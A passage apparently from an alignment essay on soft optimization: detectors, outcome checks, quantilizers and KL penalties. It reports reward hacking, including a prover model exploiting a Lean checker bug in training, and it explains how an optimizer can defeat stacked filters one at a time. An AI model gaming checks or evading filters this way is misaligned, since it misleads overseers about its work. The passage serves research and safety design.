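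The optimizer is then no longer searching a fixed region. It does best with behaviour that scores well and that the detector cannot learn to distinguish from ordinary behaviour. Retraining won't help if the detector's inputs lack the necessary information. For example, a detector that receives data only on the contents of the pepper merchant's own warehouse will never learn about the pepper in her partner's warehouse.

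If a detector could learn every difference between the agent's behavior and the base policy's, a large enough penalty would make the agent copy the base policy, because improvements are differences too. To keep the improvements, somebody has to decide which differences to allow.

This means retraining takes a lot of work. Suppose people check the 1,000 highest-scoring accepted options after each round of training, at five minutes each. Checking takes about 83 hours per round, so 50 rounds take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Designers also have to pay for the extra training, and a correction in one place can introduce errors elsewhere.

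People may also approve a bad option because they cannot see what is wrong with it. Retraining the detector on their judgement then makes it more likely to accept similar options. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* suggests that systems and their evaluators often end up with the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. This is part of a hypothesis about why reward hacking persists, so how often it happens remains uncertain.

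Retraining usually corrects an error after the optimizer has begun to exploit it. Developers can accept that delay in a simulator, or with draft answers that nobody uses, but retraining is much less useful if the first exploit does permanent damage.

### Searching harder than the tests did

The experiments with language models show that better detectors can keep the exploitable margin small when the search is moderately strong. After 158 steps of BSPO, GPT-4o's comparisons still favored the trained system's answers on average, so the search had produced a gain, while training without a typicality limit produced a loss. This result is evidence against the claim that optimizing within such a limit always makes things worse.

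But the same experiment shows that a short test can mislead. After 79 steps, even unlimited reinforcement learning looked harmless, with a win rate of 50.8%. Its answers were worse than the starting model's only at the later check, after 158 steps. BSPO might also decline with further training, or it might settle on good answers, and its results at the two checks are compatible with both.

Running one optimizer until the score stops rising would help to settle this for that optimizer. A stronger optimizer might still find accepted answers that the first one missed, even with the same typicality model.

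Average ratings can also miss rare disasters. If people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no disasters, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A system that gave a million answers a day could cause 3,000 disasters a day at that rate. A larger sample would lower that limit, but the limit would hold only for an optimizer that searches no harder than the one that produced the sample.

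## Checking outcomes as well as typicality

Even a very good typicality model only measures how much a plan resembles approved ones. A second reply to the relocation claim is to add an outcome-level check of what the plan would cause. When the pepper merchant's agent buys one ordinary sack after another, this check can add up the sacks, forecast the town's pepper price and reject the plan, even if each purchase is typical.

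Each filter can also make up for a weakness in the other. The typicality model keeps the optimizer near plans like those in the records, where forecasts tend to be most accurate. The outcome-level check catches harm from ordinary steps, which the typicality model would let through.

### Two filters in a row

Suppose the typicality model misses one bad plan in 1,000, and so does the outcome-level check. If their errors are independent, the share of bad plans that pass both is

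1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

To get the same result from the typicality model alone, designers would have to make it a thousand times as accurate.

Without independence, the second factor has to be the share of plans the check misses among those that the typicality model has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(check misses, given that the model misses).

That share can be far above 1 in 1,000, because some bad plans are harder to recognize than others. Say 1% of bad plans are subtle, and each filter misses a tenth of the subtle ones and none of the rest. Each filter still misses one bad plan in 1,000 overall, but 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, get past both. That is a hundred times as many as before. If the check misses every bad plan the model misses, it adds nothing.

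The two filters will probably share some false accepts if designers train both on the same records. If past plans never varied in the feature that makes a false accept harmful, a forecasting model couldn't have learned that feature's effects from them either.

Search reduces the gain from adding a second check, even when the two checks' errors are independent. An optimizer has to try about a million bad plans, instead of 1,000, to find one that passes both checks, which is an obstacle only for a weak optimizer.

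The optimizer may also be able to defeat the filters one at a time. Suppose the typicality model depends only on how a plan words its steps, and the check depends only on the plan's totals. After about 1,000 attempts, the optimizer finds a wording that the model wrongly accepts. It keeps that wording and tries about 1,000 ways of arranging the totals. This takes about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. The optimizer needs a separate result from each filter to do this, so designers can make it harder by revealing only whether a plan passed both.

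### How far to trust each check

Designers can test outcomes in several ways. The table lists them roughly from most to least trustworthy.

| Check | What it can establish | How it fails | Works before the plan starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stated claim follows from stated assumptions | The claim or the assumptions don't match what people care about | Yes |
| Measurement | What happened to the measured quantities | It comes too late, or measures the wrong thing | No |
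| A model's forecast | What will probably happen | It is wrong about unfamiliar plans | Yes |
| Human judgement | Whether the plan seems acceptable to somebody who examines it | The harm is hidden, or the plan is too long to examine | Yes |

The order of the last two is debatable. Designers can compare thousands of forecasts with past results and learn how often the model is wrong, which they can rarely do for a reviewer. But a reviewer may notice a problem that nobody thought to forecast.

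### Proofs that Lean never checked

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel verifies every inference, which makes Lean about as close to an exact test as designers can get. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained language models to write Lean proofs, with a reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 otherwise.

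Ren and colleagues' largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. To their surprise, a model with only 7 billion parameters solved 13 problems that the large one had not. The small model often used a technique involving cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. The large model never used it in its proofs. Ren and colleagues presented the technique as a skill that the small model had discovered.

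In May 2025, Lean users found that at least three of DeepSeek's proofs were wrong, including two of the small model's Putnam solutions. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, explained why Lean had accepted them. The proofs used a command that searches Lean's library for relevant facts and leaves a placeholder where the rest of the proof should go. Lean normally warns about placeholders. But in the version DeepSeek used, a certain type mismatch made Lean stop processing the theorem, and the placeholder suppressed the error message, so Lean reported no problem even though the theorem had never reached the kernel. The technique with cardinal numbers was one way to cause the mismatch. Zhu reduced the trick to a three-line "proof" of a false statement.

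Running more checks would not necessarily have helped, since three checks missed the same problem. Zhu found that the editor showed no errors, the project built successfully, and a separate tool for rechecking theorems reported no errors, probably because there was no theorem to recheck. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, pointed out that a command listing the axioms behind a theorem would have exposed the problem, since it fails when the theorem does not exist. A program for grading students' homework also detected the problem and reported "Declaration not found in submission".

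*LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model may have learned the trick in training, and that this could explain why it beat the large one on some problems. That is plausible because the training rewarded any proof that Lean seemed to accept, but three confirmed cases don't show how much of the advantage came from the bug. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), a revised version of DeepSeek's paper gives results with the bug fixed.

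The error was in the software around the kernel, not in the kernel itself, and during training the model learned to earn reward from a flaw that, as far as Zhu knew, nobody had reported before. A test can therefore be almost perfect on the proofs people write and still have a flaw that an optimizer exploits. But because the test was nearly exact, the damage was limited. Rute expected the correction to lower DeepSeek's score on MiniF2F, another set of problems, by less than a percentage point. Once people understood the bug, they could also identify the bad proofs with certainty, which designers usually can't do with the outcomes a typicality model wrongly accepts.

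A prover can also get credit for solving a badly translated problem without exploiting a bug. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a careless translation can change what a statement means. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems and their variants. They found 398 defects that a program could certify, including statements with counterexamples and statements whose assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so a prover can solve such a problem with a valid proof unrelated to the intended mathematics. Rute noted that one proof in DeepSeek's paper was for a mistranslated problem.

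Proofs about plans would have the same gap. Somebody could prove that the merchant never holds more than 100 sacks, and the proof would be valid even if her partner's warehouse held another 200. *who watches the watchers* describes a similar gap in a compression program with machine-checked proofs. One bug was in the code that reads file headers, which nobody had proved anything about, and another was in the Lean runtime, which every proof assumes is correct.

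### One proof built to pass two checkers

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. This time the kernel itself was at fault. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check some of the information attached to certain data types, which made it possible to prove anything.

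Lean users can protect themselves against kernel bugs by running a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in a different programming language. Nanoda checked the place that the kernel skipped. But a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and the proof contained an expression in that place that the old version wrongly accepted.

A randomly chosen false proof would almost never trigger both bugs. This one did because its construction combined them. Search can defeat two filters with independent errors in the same way. Because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, De Moura still concluded that independent checking works, as long as people keep both checkers up to date. That seems right, since the current version of nanoda no longer had the bug the proof relied on. Lean's notes for a later version also mention kernel bugs that could defeat the standard checking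 tool unless people ran an external checker too.

### Forecasts, measurements and harm that cannot be undone

Most plans have effects that nobody can describe precisely enough for a proof, so designers have to forecast them. Suppose a model forecasts damage with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the check rejects any plan with forecast damage above 1. A plan that would do 4 units of damage passes only if its forecast is at least 3 units too low, which happens about once in 740 times. If the optimizer considers 100,000 such plans, about 135 will be forecast to do little damage and pass.

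Measuring the outcome avoids forecast errors. After a season of trading, anyone can count the pepper in a warehouse, and the count is reliable however cleverly the agent chose its purchases. But people might count the wrong warehouse, and they can only count after the agent has acted. That delay is acceptable when they can reverse the result, for example by selling the surplus pepper.

When an outcome is permanent, such as a death or an extinction, measuring it can only prevent a repetition. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 plans, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a permanent disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Checking each result afterwards doesn't lower that chance, because the check detects the first disaster only once it has happened.

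Designers can sometimes measure partway through instead. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* calls a plan "abortable" if it can turn into a low-impact plan fairly quickly at any time. If an AI is building nanomachines, pressing the abort button has to switch off the nanomachines as well as the AI. Abortability makes measurement useful for more kinds of plan, but people still have to recognize the danger before the plan passes a point of no return. A trial with ten sacks of pepper would not show what happens to the price when one trader holds most of the town's supply.

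### What a reviewer can miss

A reviewer can miss harm that leaves no visible sign, such as poison in a burrito, or harm that builds up over a thousand acceptable steps. Length alone can also hide a problem. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written Lean proof would pass the standard checking tool and then survive 48 hours of expert attention. The specialist who bet against it argued that cheating in Lean requires conspicuous commands and that experts can inspect a proof in many ways. People who reviewed Kumar's Collatz proof did find the trick. But even the specialist who bet against a flawed proof surviving worried about a small exploit inside a very large one, since a language model can write 100 million lines, which would take a person more than three years to read at one line per second without a break.

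A summary would save time, but its author decides what to include. In a forum comment on a related design, Eli pointed out that if a system's model of people lacks something they care about, the system may rank a plan highly despite some abhorrent element and never flag that element for review. He thought teams of people could help somewhat by spending a great deal of time exploring simulations of the plan, because they might find things the system had not flagged.

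### Referring unusual steps to a person

Yudkowsky's first suggestion for strengthening conservatism was that the AI should check with a user before taking unusual steps or achieving its goal in unusual ways. He noted that this would have the standard problems of user checking. Part of the unsolved problem described in Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* is enabling a user to verify, by asking further questions, that a plan is really all right.

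Referral is most useful for good plans that a strict limit would reject. A person who understood AlphaGo's 37th move could have approved it. But the typicality model refers only the plans it classifies as unusual, so referral can't catch bad plans that it mistakes for typical ones. Suppose the model misses one bad plan in 1,000, and the user wrongly approves one in 1,000 of the bad plans that the model refers. About two bad plans in 1,000 then get through, compared with one in 1,000 if the designers had rejected every plan the model classified as unusual.

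A plan needs to pass only one of the two filters, so their protection doesn't multiply as it would if the plan had to pass both. Designers could have the user review accepted plans as well, but that would take much more time. A less time-consuming improvement, which Yudkowsky proposed, is to refer unusual outcomes to the user as well as unusual steps. A plan would then escape review only if its steps and its expected outcome both looked ordinary.

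The user also has to stay alert. Suppose one step in 10,000 is harmful, and the model refers 99% of harmful steps and 1% of harmless ones to the user. Out of a million steps, the user sees 99 harmful ones among about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them takes about 840 hours at five minutes each, and a user who approves them all is right 99% of the time.

### The only option with a special property

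The second suggestion was to reject an option if it is the only accepted one with a special property, as the point at the edge of the fertilizer disc was with its high score. Suppose an AI searches for the cheapest burrito, and only one of a million burritos accepted by the typicality model costs less than a penny. That burrito is suspicious even if nobody knows what is wrong with it. The rule would reject it, but if several burritos cost less than a penny, the rule would miss them all because none would be the only one.

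Yudkowsky saw a self-reference problem in this rule, which arises if "being the burrito that the AI plans to make" counts as a special property. Once the AI picks burrito A, A is the only burrito with that property, so the rule classes it as exceptional. If the AI switches to burrito B, B becomes exceptional for the same reason. Every choice fails this way, including an ordinary burrito picked at random.

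Excluding properties that mention the AI's plans would not be enough, because other properties can describe the plans' effects. If the AI orders beans for delivery at 6:15, burrito A may be the only one made from the beans that arrived then. If designers instead counted only the property that the search maximizes, the rule would reject every winner that isn't tied, since the cheapest burrito would be the only one at its price.

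A looser rule could pass an option if many other accepted options score about as well. The cheapest burrito would pass if, say, 1,000 others cost nearly as little. This avoids the loop, because the result doesn't depend on which burrito the AI picks. It also leaves little reason to insist on the cheapest burrito, since any of the thousand would do almost as well.

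## Quantilizers: choosing at random among good typical options

If a thousand burritos cost almost the same as the cheapest one, an AI could pick one of them at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a general version, called quantilization, in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a trusted person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

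Within that fraction, the quantilizer keeps the base's proportions. Suppose a cook follows recipe A 5% of the time, B 15% and C 80%, and A scores highest and C lowest. A 0.1-quantilizer fills its top 10% with all of A's 5% and another 5% from B, so it chooses each of them half the time. At q = 1, it imitates the cook exactly. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over everything the cook might do.

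Recipe A became ten times as likely as before, which is the largest increase a 0.1-quantilizer allows. Write D for the base distribution and Q for the quantilizer's. For every action a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, meaning harm that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a),

so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base's. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose cost is at most 10 times the base's, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose cost is at most 100 times.

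If the base causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.001-quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top 0.1%. If disasters score no better than other actions, the rate stays at one in a million. A maximizer choosing from the same actions would cause a disaster every time if a disastrous action had the highest score.

### What happens to false accepts

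In the earlier example, an optimizer searched a million typical plans and 1,000 false accepts whose scores had twice the usual spread. The table shows what quantilizers would do if the base distribution gave all these plans equal probability.

| Agent | Average score | Most false accepts the bound allows | False accepts in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| q = 0.1 | 1.8 | 1% | 0.3% |
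| q = 0.01 | 2.7 | 10% | 1.2% |
| q = 0.001 | 3.4 | 100% | 6% |
| Maximizer | 6.5 | no useful bound | over 99% |

Searching more plans makes a maximizer riskier, but it only improves a quantilizer's estimate of where the top q fraction begins. A quantilizer's risk depends on how much probability the base distribution gives to false accepts, not on whether a search can find one. It therefore doesn't fit the relocation claim's assumption that the agent searches for the highest-scoring accepted option.

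A quantilizer also avoids the edge in the fertilizer example. Among a farmer's past choices, the top 10% by amount of fertilizer have an average true value of 0.13, compared with −0.5 for all past choices. This holds whether his choices vary in two dimensions or a hundred, because the quantilizer selects only on fertilizer and leaves everything else as the farmer would choose it. The maximizer limited to a ball did far worse in a hundred dimensions than in two.

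The protection reduces performance somewhat. People would have played AlphaGo's 37th move about once in 10,000 times, so a 0.001-quantilizer of human play would choose it at most 10% of the time, however accurately it estimated the chance of winning.

### Why the choice has to be random

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any policy whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the base's. The result assumes that designers know nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative, so the guarantee must hold for every such cost.

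If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, the whole hidden cost might fall on that action, and the policy would break the limit. So a policy meets the limit for every possible cost only if it keeps each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. The highest-scoring policy under those caps gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

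Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, used the same reasoning against methods that mix imitation with maximizing. Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest value of

score(a) + β ln D(a),

where the second term favours actions that are common under the base. Take β = 1, an ordinary plan with a score of 5 and a base probability of 10%, and a strange plan with a score of 20 and a base probability of one in a million. The ordinary plan gets 5 − 2.3 = 2.7 and the strange one 20 − 13.8 = 6.2. The agent therefore picks the strange plan every time, a million times as often as the base.

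If the strange plan does a million units of hidden damage and nothing else does any, the base's expected damage is 1 unit per decision and the agent's is a million. A 0.1-quantilizer's is at most 10. As the options become more finely divided, each has a smaller base probability, and the loss from always choosing one of them has no upper limit. A larger β changes which action the agent settles on, but it still settles on one. (A penalty on the KL divergence of the agent's whole distribution works differently, because its optimum spreads probability over many actions.)

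Always choosing the plan at the 95th percentile would not help, since all the hidden cost might fall on that one plan. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a 2023 question from Alex Altair about why quantilizers don't skip the very top of the ranking, where edge instantiation seems most likely. Under Taylor's assumptions, the hidden cost might fall anywhere, so a policy that skips the top 1% and uses the next 10% gives up some score without improving the guarantee. Skipping the top makes sense only if designers have some reason to think the score is least reliable there, as they often do.

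### Hidden benefits that cancel hidden costs

The bound depends on hidden costs never being negative, so an action's score can be too high but never too low. Suppose 90% of the base's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden cost of 9.1. The base's average is 0.9 − 0.91 = −0.01. If the harmful 10% also score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only those and loses 9.1 every time, which is 910 times the base's average loss.

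Taylor worried that many ordinary actions could turn out either very good or very bad in the long run, if small events have large and unpredictable consequences. The benefits and harms roughly cancel for a person who can't tell these actions apart, but a quantilizer may keep much of the harm without the benefit that balanced it.

Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the score leaves out. In each case, designers know only that the base distribution does well enough on average.

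| What the score leaves out | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a limit, but costs may be unlimited | Quantilizing |
| Costs have a limit, but benefits may be unlimited | Maximizing or imitating |
| Neither has a limit | Imitating |

When possible losses are limited, a maximizer may as well take the highest-scoring option unless imitation is expected to do better. When neither losses nor gains are limited, even a slight departure from the base distribution could lead to an unlimited loss. In an earlier discussion of these results, Carey thought this last case best described a fully general autonomous AI, whose actions could have complex effects far into the future. Quantilizing suits narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than people is enough and any large surprise is likely to be bad.

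### A base that is safe enough

Since a quantilizer can multiply the base's risk by 1/q, the base has to be much safer than designers need the quantilizer to be. To promise at most one disaster in 1,000 decisions with q = 0.001, they need to know that the base causes at most one in a million. They can be about 95% confident of that if they watch the base make 3 million decisions without a disaster. After only 1,000 decisions without one, the base's disaster rate could still be 0.3%, so a 0.001-quantilizer would have no guarantee.

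The base will usually be a learned imitation of people, and Cohen and colleagues showed that an imitator may sometimes do things the people never do. If the imitator gives a dangerous email a probability of 0.5%, a 0.1-quantilizer may send it 5% of the time, and a 0.005-quantilizer may send it every time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers using a language model as the base. Developers could train a model on human writing, then ask it to continue a description of how a good and capable person would carry out some task. Most continuations might be safe, but the model could also write as someone who is less good than they believe, or even as a deceptive AI pretending to be an excellent biologist. With a small q, the quantilizer reaches further into such unlikely text. Jermyn concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base to the extent that it is more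 powerful.

He also thought the method took a lot of computation. The simplest way to build a 0.001-quantilizer is to draw about 1,000 samples for every answer, which is equivalent to halving the set of possible answers only about ten times. One reader replied that developers might avoid the repeated sampling by training a second model on the filtered answers, but was more concerned that the training text itself might not be safe.

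The base also determines whether a quantilizer will hand its task to a maximizer, as an agent that settles for "good enough" might. MIRI pointed out that building a maximizer is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would build a maximizer in one decision out of a million, a 0.001-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of building one each time it decides. That is much safer than using a maximizer, but over thousands of decisions the quantilizer could still be likely to build one.

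### Choosing q

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, described two ways to get q wrong. If q is too large, the top fraction includes so many mediocre plans that the agent achieves little, and if it is too small, every plan in the top fraction may be harmful. In the fertilizer example, average true value peaks at 0.36 when q is about a third and falls to −0.9 when q is 0.01. Some scores can be high only if the agent does harm, and then no small q is safe. Armstrong took that case as a sign that the designers had chosen a terrible score.

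Armstrong suggested choosing among plans that score within a given percentage of the best. This lets in fewer mediocre plans but makes it more likely that all the accepted plans are harmful. In the cauldron example, where the best plan brings 4,000 buckets, the plans within 10% of it bring at least 3,600. The rule works better when the goal has a known maximum that an ordinary plan can reach. Armstrong imagined asking an AI for a single paperclip, with no credit for more, and leaving simple machinery nearby for melting and stretching steel. If there is one safe plan with a high score, there are probably many similar ones. Designers still have to predict that a safe plan exists, but they can be fairly confident of that when they could make the paperclip themselves.

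*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes calculating how hard to optimize from how reliable the score is. Taylor had already derived a simple version. If the score is wrong by at most k on average under the base, it is wrong by at most k/q on average under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's true value is therefore at least

(average score of the top q) − k/q,

and designers can choose the q that makes this highest. The next table does so for scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

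| Average error k | Best q | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 2.7 |

A more accurate score thus justifies a smaller q. With k = 0.01, reducing q to 0.001 would lower the guarantee to about −6.6, even though the average score would rise.

Gillen's own version describes the agent's uncertainty about value in more detail, and the best policy is then not always a quantilizer. When the estimates at the top of the ranking are too noisy, the best policy excludes the top-ranked plans, as Altair's question suggested. Designers could measure the score's reliability by testing it on ordinary plans kept out of its training, but such a test can miss rare, enormous errors. An error of 10,000 in one plan out of a million adds 0.01 to the average error, yet a test on 1,000 plans would almost certainly miss it. Gillen assumes that all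 values lie between 0 and 1, which rules out such errors but also limits how bad a disaster can be.

One reader worried that developers would always be tempted to optimize slightly harder, since each small step does little extra damage, and might notice only after they had gone too far. Gillen thought a calculated value of q would be somewhat less tempting to change than one chosen by hand. The calculation gives designers a reason not to optimize harder, but it can't prevent a competitor from doing so.

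### Ten decisions in a row

The bound covers a single decision. If an agent makes ten decisions with q = 0.1, each action can become up to ten times as likely, so a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10^10 times as likely. A harmful sequence that the base distribution would produce once in ten billion attempts could then happen every time.

Taylor illustrated the difference with two numbers between 0 and 1, where the score is their sum and the base picks both uniformly at random. An agent that quantilizes each number separately with q = 0.125 always picks two numbers above 0.875, which the base does 1 time in 64. An agent that quantilizes the pair with the same q picks at random among pairs whose sum is at least 1.5. Both of its numbers are above 0.875 1 time in 8, the most the bound allows.

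Repeated quantilizing is safe if the harm from each decision adds up. If every burrito has its own small chance of being poisonous, an agent that makes ten of them with q = 0.1 poisons at most ten times as many people, on average, as the cook would by making ten. Repeated quantilizing is dangerous when the harm depends on the combination of decisions. Taylor's example is an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the result as a program. The agent could write a hostile AI this way, even though each trade is at most twice as likely as it would be under a base distribution that buys and sells at random.

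She thought quantilizing each decision is usually safe in practice, and the example is deliberately strange. In the pepper merchant's more ordinary case, if buying scores slightly higher than selling, a 0.5-quantilizer buys on every deal and soon corners the market.

Designers can quantilize the whole season instead. The merchant's usual trading would corner the market about once in 450 million seasons, so an agent that quantilizes whole seasons with q = 0.001 does it at most once in 450,000. But this leaves the agent little room to improve on her. If it spread q evenly over 1,000 deals, it could rule out only the worst 0.7% of options on each deal, because 0.993^1000 is about 0.001. It also has to choose a plan for the whole season before the first deal. Gillen suggests sampling the steps one at a time, each conditional on the steps before it. This gives the same result as quantilizing the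 whole plan if the agent calculates the conditional probabilities correctly, but to do that it has to anticipate how the steps combine.

Vanessa Kosoy developed a middle course in 2018. She considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states, with a hidden penalty that depends only on which state the agent is in. Then it isn't necessary to limit how likely each sequence of actions becomes. It is enough to limit how much more time the agent spends in any state than the base does. Her agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

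(average score) − η × max over states s of (agent's share of time in s / base's share of time in s),

where η is the largest average hidden penalty the base might have. If the base spends a millionth of its time in a state where one trader holds most of the pepper, and no ratio exceeds 1,000, the agent spends at most a thousandth of its time there, however many deals it makes.

Kosoy proved that, with the usual way of discounting later steps, such a policy needs to consider only the current state, though it generally has to randomize. A computer can find the policy in time that grows reasonably with the size of the problem, so this kind of quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. Like Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of occupancy measures, it works only if the state description includes whatever matters. For the share-trading AI, the state would have to include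 the growing file, which has 2^1,000,000 possible contents by the end. Kosoy also assumed that the agent already knows how its actions change the state.

### A maximizer with ten bits

In 2021 a LessWrong user called itaibn argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer that can output only a limited number of bits. For a quantilizer with fraction q, the limit is about log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 10 bits for q = 0.001 and 20 bits for q = 0.000001.

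If the base halves a strategy's weight with every extra bit needed to describe it, a strategy that takes n bits to describe has about 2^−n of the total weight. A quantilizer with q of about that size must then do roughly as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, in a fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the base, one of the first few thousand is almost certain to be in the top 0.1%. A maximizer can name that strategy by its place on the list, which takes 10 bits plus a small constant. itaibn judged quantilizers a failure because people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with that approach.

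This shows that the two agents get similar scores, not that they are equally safe. The limited maximizer picks the same strategy every time, so if that strategy is harmful, it always does harm. A quantilizer picks it at most 1/q times as often as the base does. The argument also needs a base that gives short descriptions high probability. Under such a base, a 30-bit instruction to run some dangerous program would have a probability of about one in a billion, but a careful person might be far less likely to follow it. The comparison is still useful as a warning about very small values of q. With q = 10^−30, the limited maximizer gets about 100 bits, and it is much harder to say that the limit rules out anything in particular.

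### Quantilizers in practice

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. For each task, he used an imperfect score to rank recordings of people doing it, then trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the score.

In the first task, a driver had to get a car out of a valley quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. The reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In the second, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and the learner leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The learner used this trick, which Carey counted as unwanted.

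The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learner at all three tasks by the true measure, but not much better than plain imitation. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is true of the reinforcement learners but not of imitation.

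The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden part of the true value could only lower that value, yet quantilizing worked best in the hopping task. One likely reason is that Carey had less data for pinball. With 380 recorded games, the top 1% would be about four games, compared with about 38 recordings for the hopping robot. The theorems are about exact quantilizers of a known base, and a network trained on a handful of games only roughly approximates one.

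The closest tests on language models use best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. A particular answer's chance of appearing among N samples is at most N times its base probability, so best-of-N has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but its average score is slightly lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 samples averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75.

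*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how true value changes as such methods optimize harder. True value may rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, optimizing past a certain threshold distorts the model's answers without improving them, and the paper develops ways to find that threshold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes a similar point about large N, where the chosen answers can differ substantially from the model's typical ones and become worse.

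These results agree with Taylor's bound, which allows up to 1,000 times the base's hidden cost when N is 1,000. Such a loose bound can still rule out catastrophes if the base almost never causes them, but it doesn't prevent a gradual decline in ordinary quality, because small errors are already common in the base. Tests that measure only average quality therefore provide little evidence about the rare disasters that quantilizers are supposed to limit.

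## Divergence penalties: when staying close to a base policy limits the loss

Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty, which, unlike a quantilizer, doesn't cap how much more likely each action can become. The system can therefore still make a very harmful option much more likely if that option scores high enough. How far the system can exploit the score depends on how large the score's errors are, which divergence is used, and how closely the score tracks true value in the base policy's ordinary behaviour.

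### True value rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true value changes as a language model moves away from its starting point. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, their measure of true value, rose and then fell.

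Two formulas fitted the results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true value was

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N sampling,

d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a sets how fast true value rises at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors cancel that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-N reaches its highest true value at d = 2 (4 nats, or about 150 samples per answer) and falls back to its starting level at d = 4 (16 nats, or about 24 million samples). Under the formulas, whatever the values of a and b, the true value returns to its starting level at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-N and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold that far out, developers who overshoot the peak's KL divergence by a factor of two or three lose some of the gain but still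 do better than the base policy.

In one real test of the formulas, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true value. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline in true value and may have made it worse.

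The curve does not give a single KL budget that is safe for every system. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same true value, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the score nor true value. A small, targeted change can also have a large effect. In these experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, because true value depended only on the KL distance reached. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. They also warned that the formulas may not hold for a system that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

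### How large a budget the data can support

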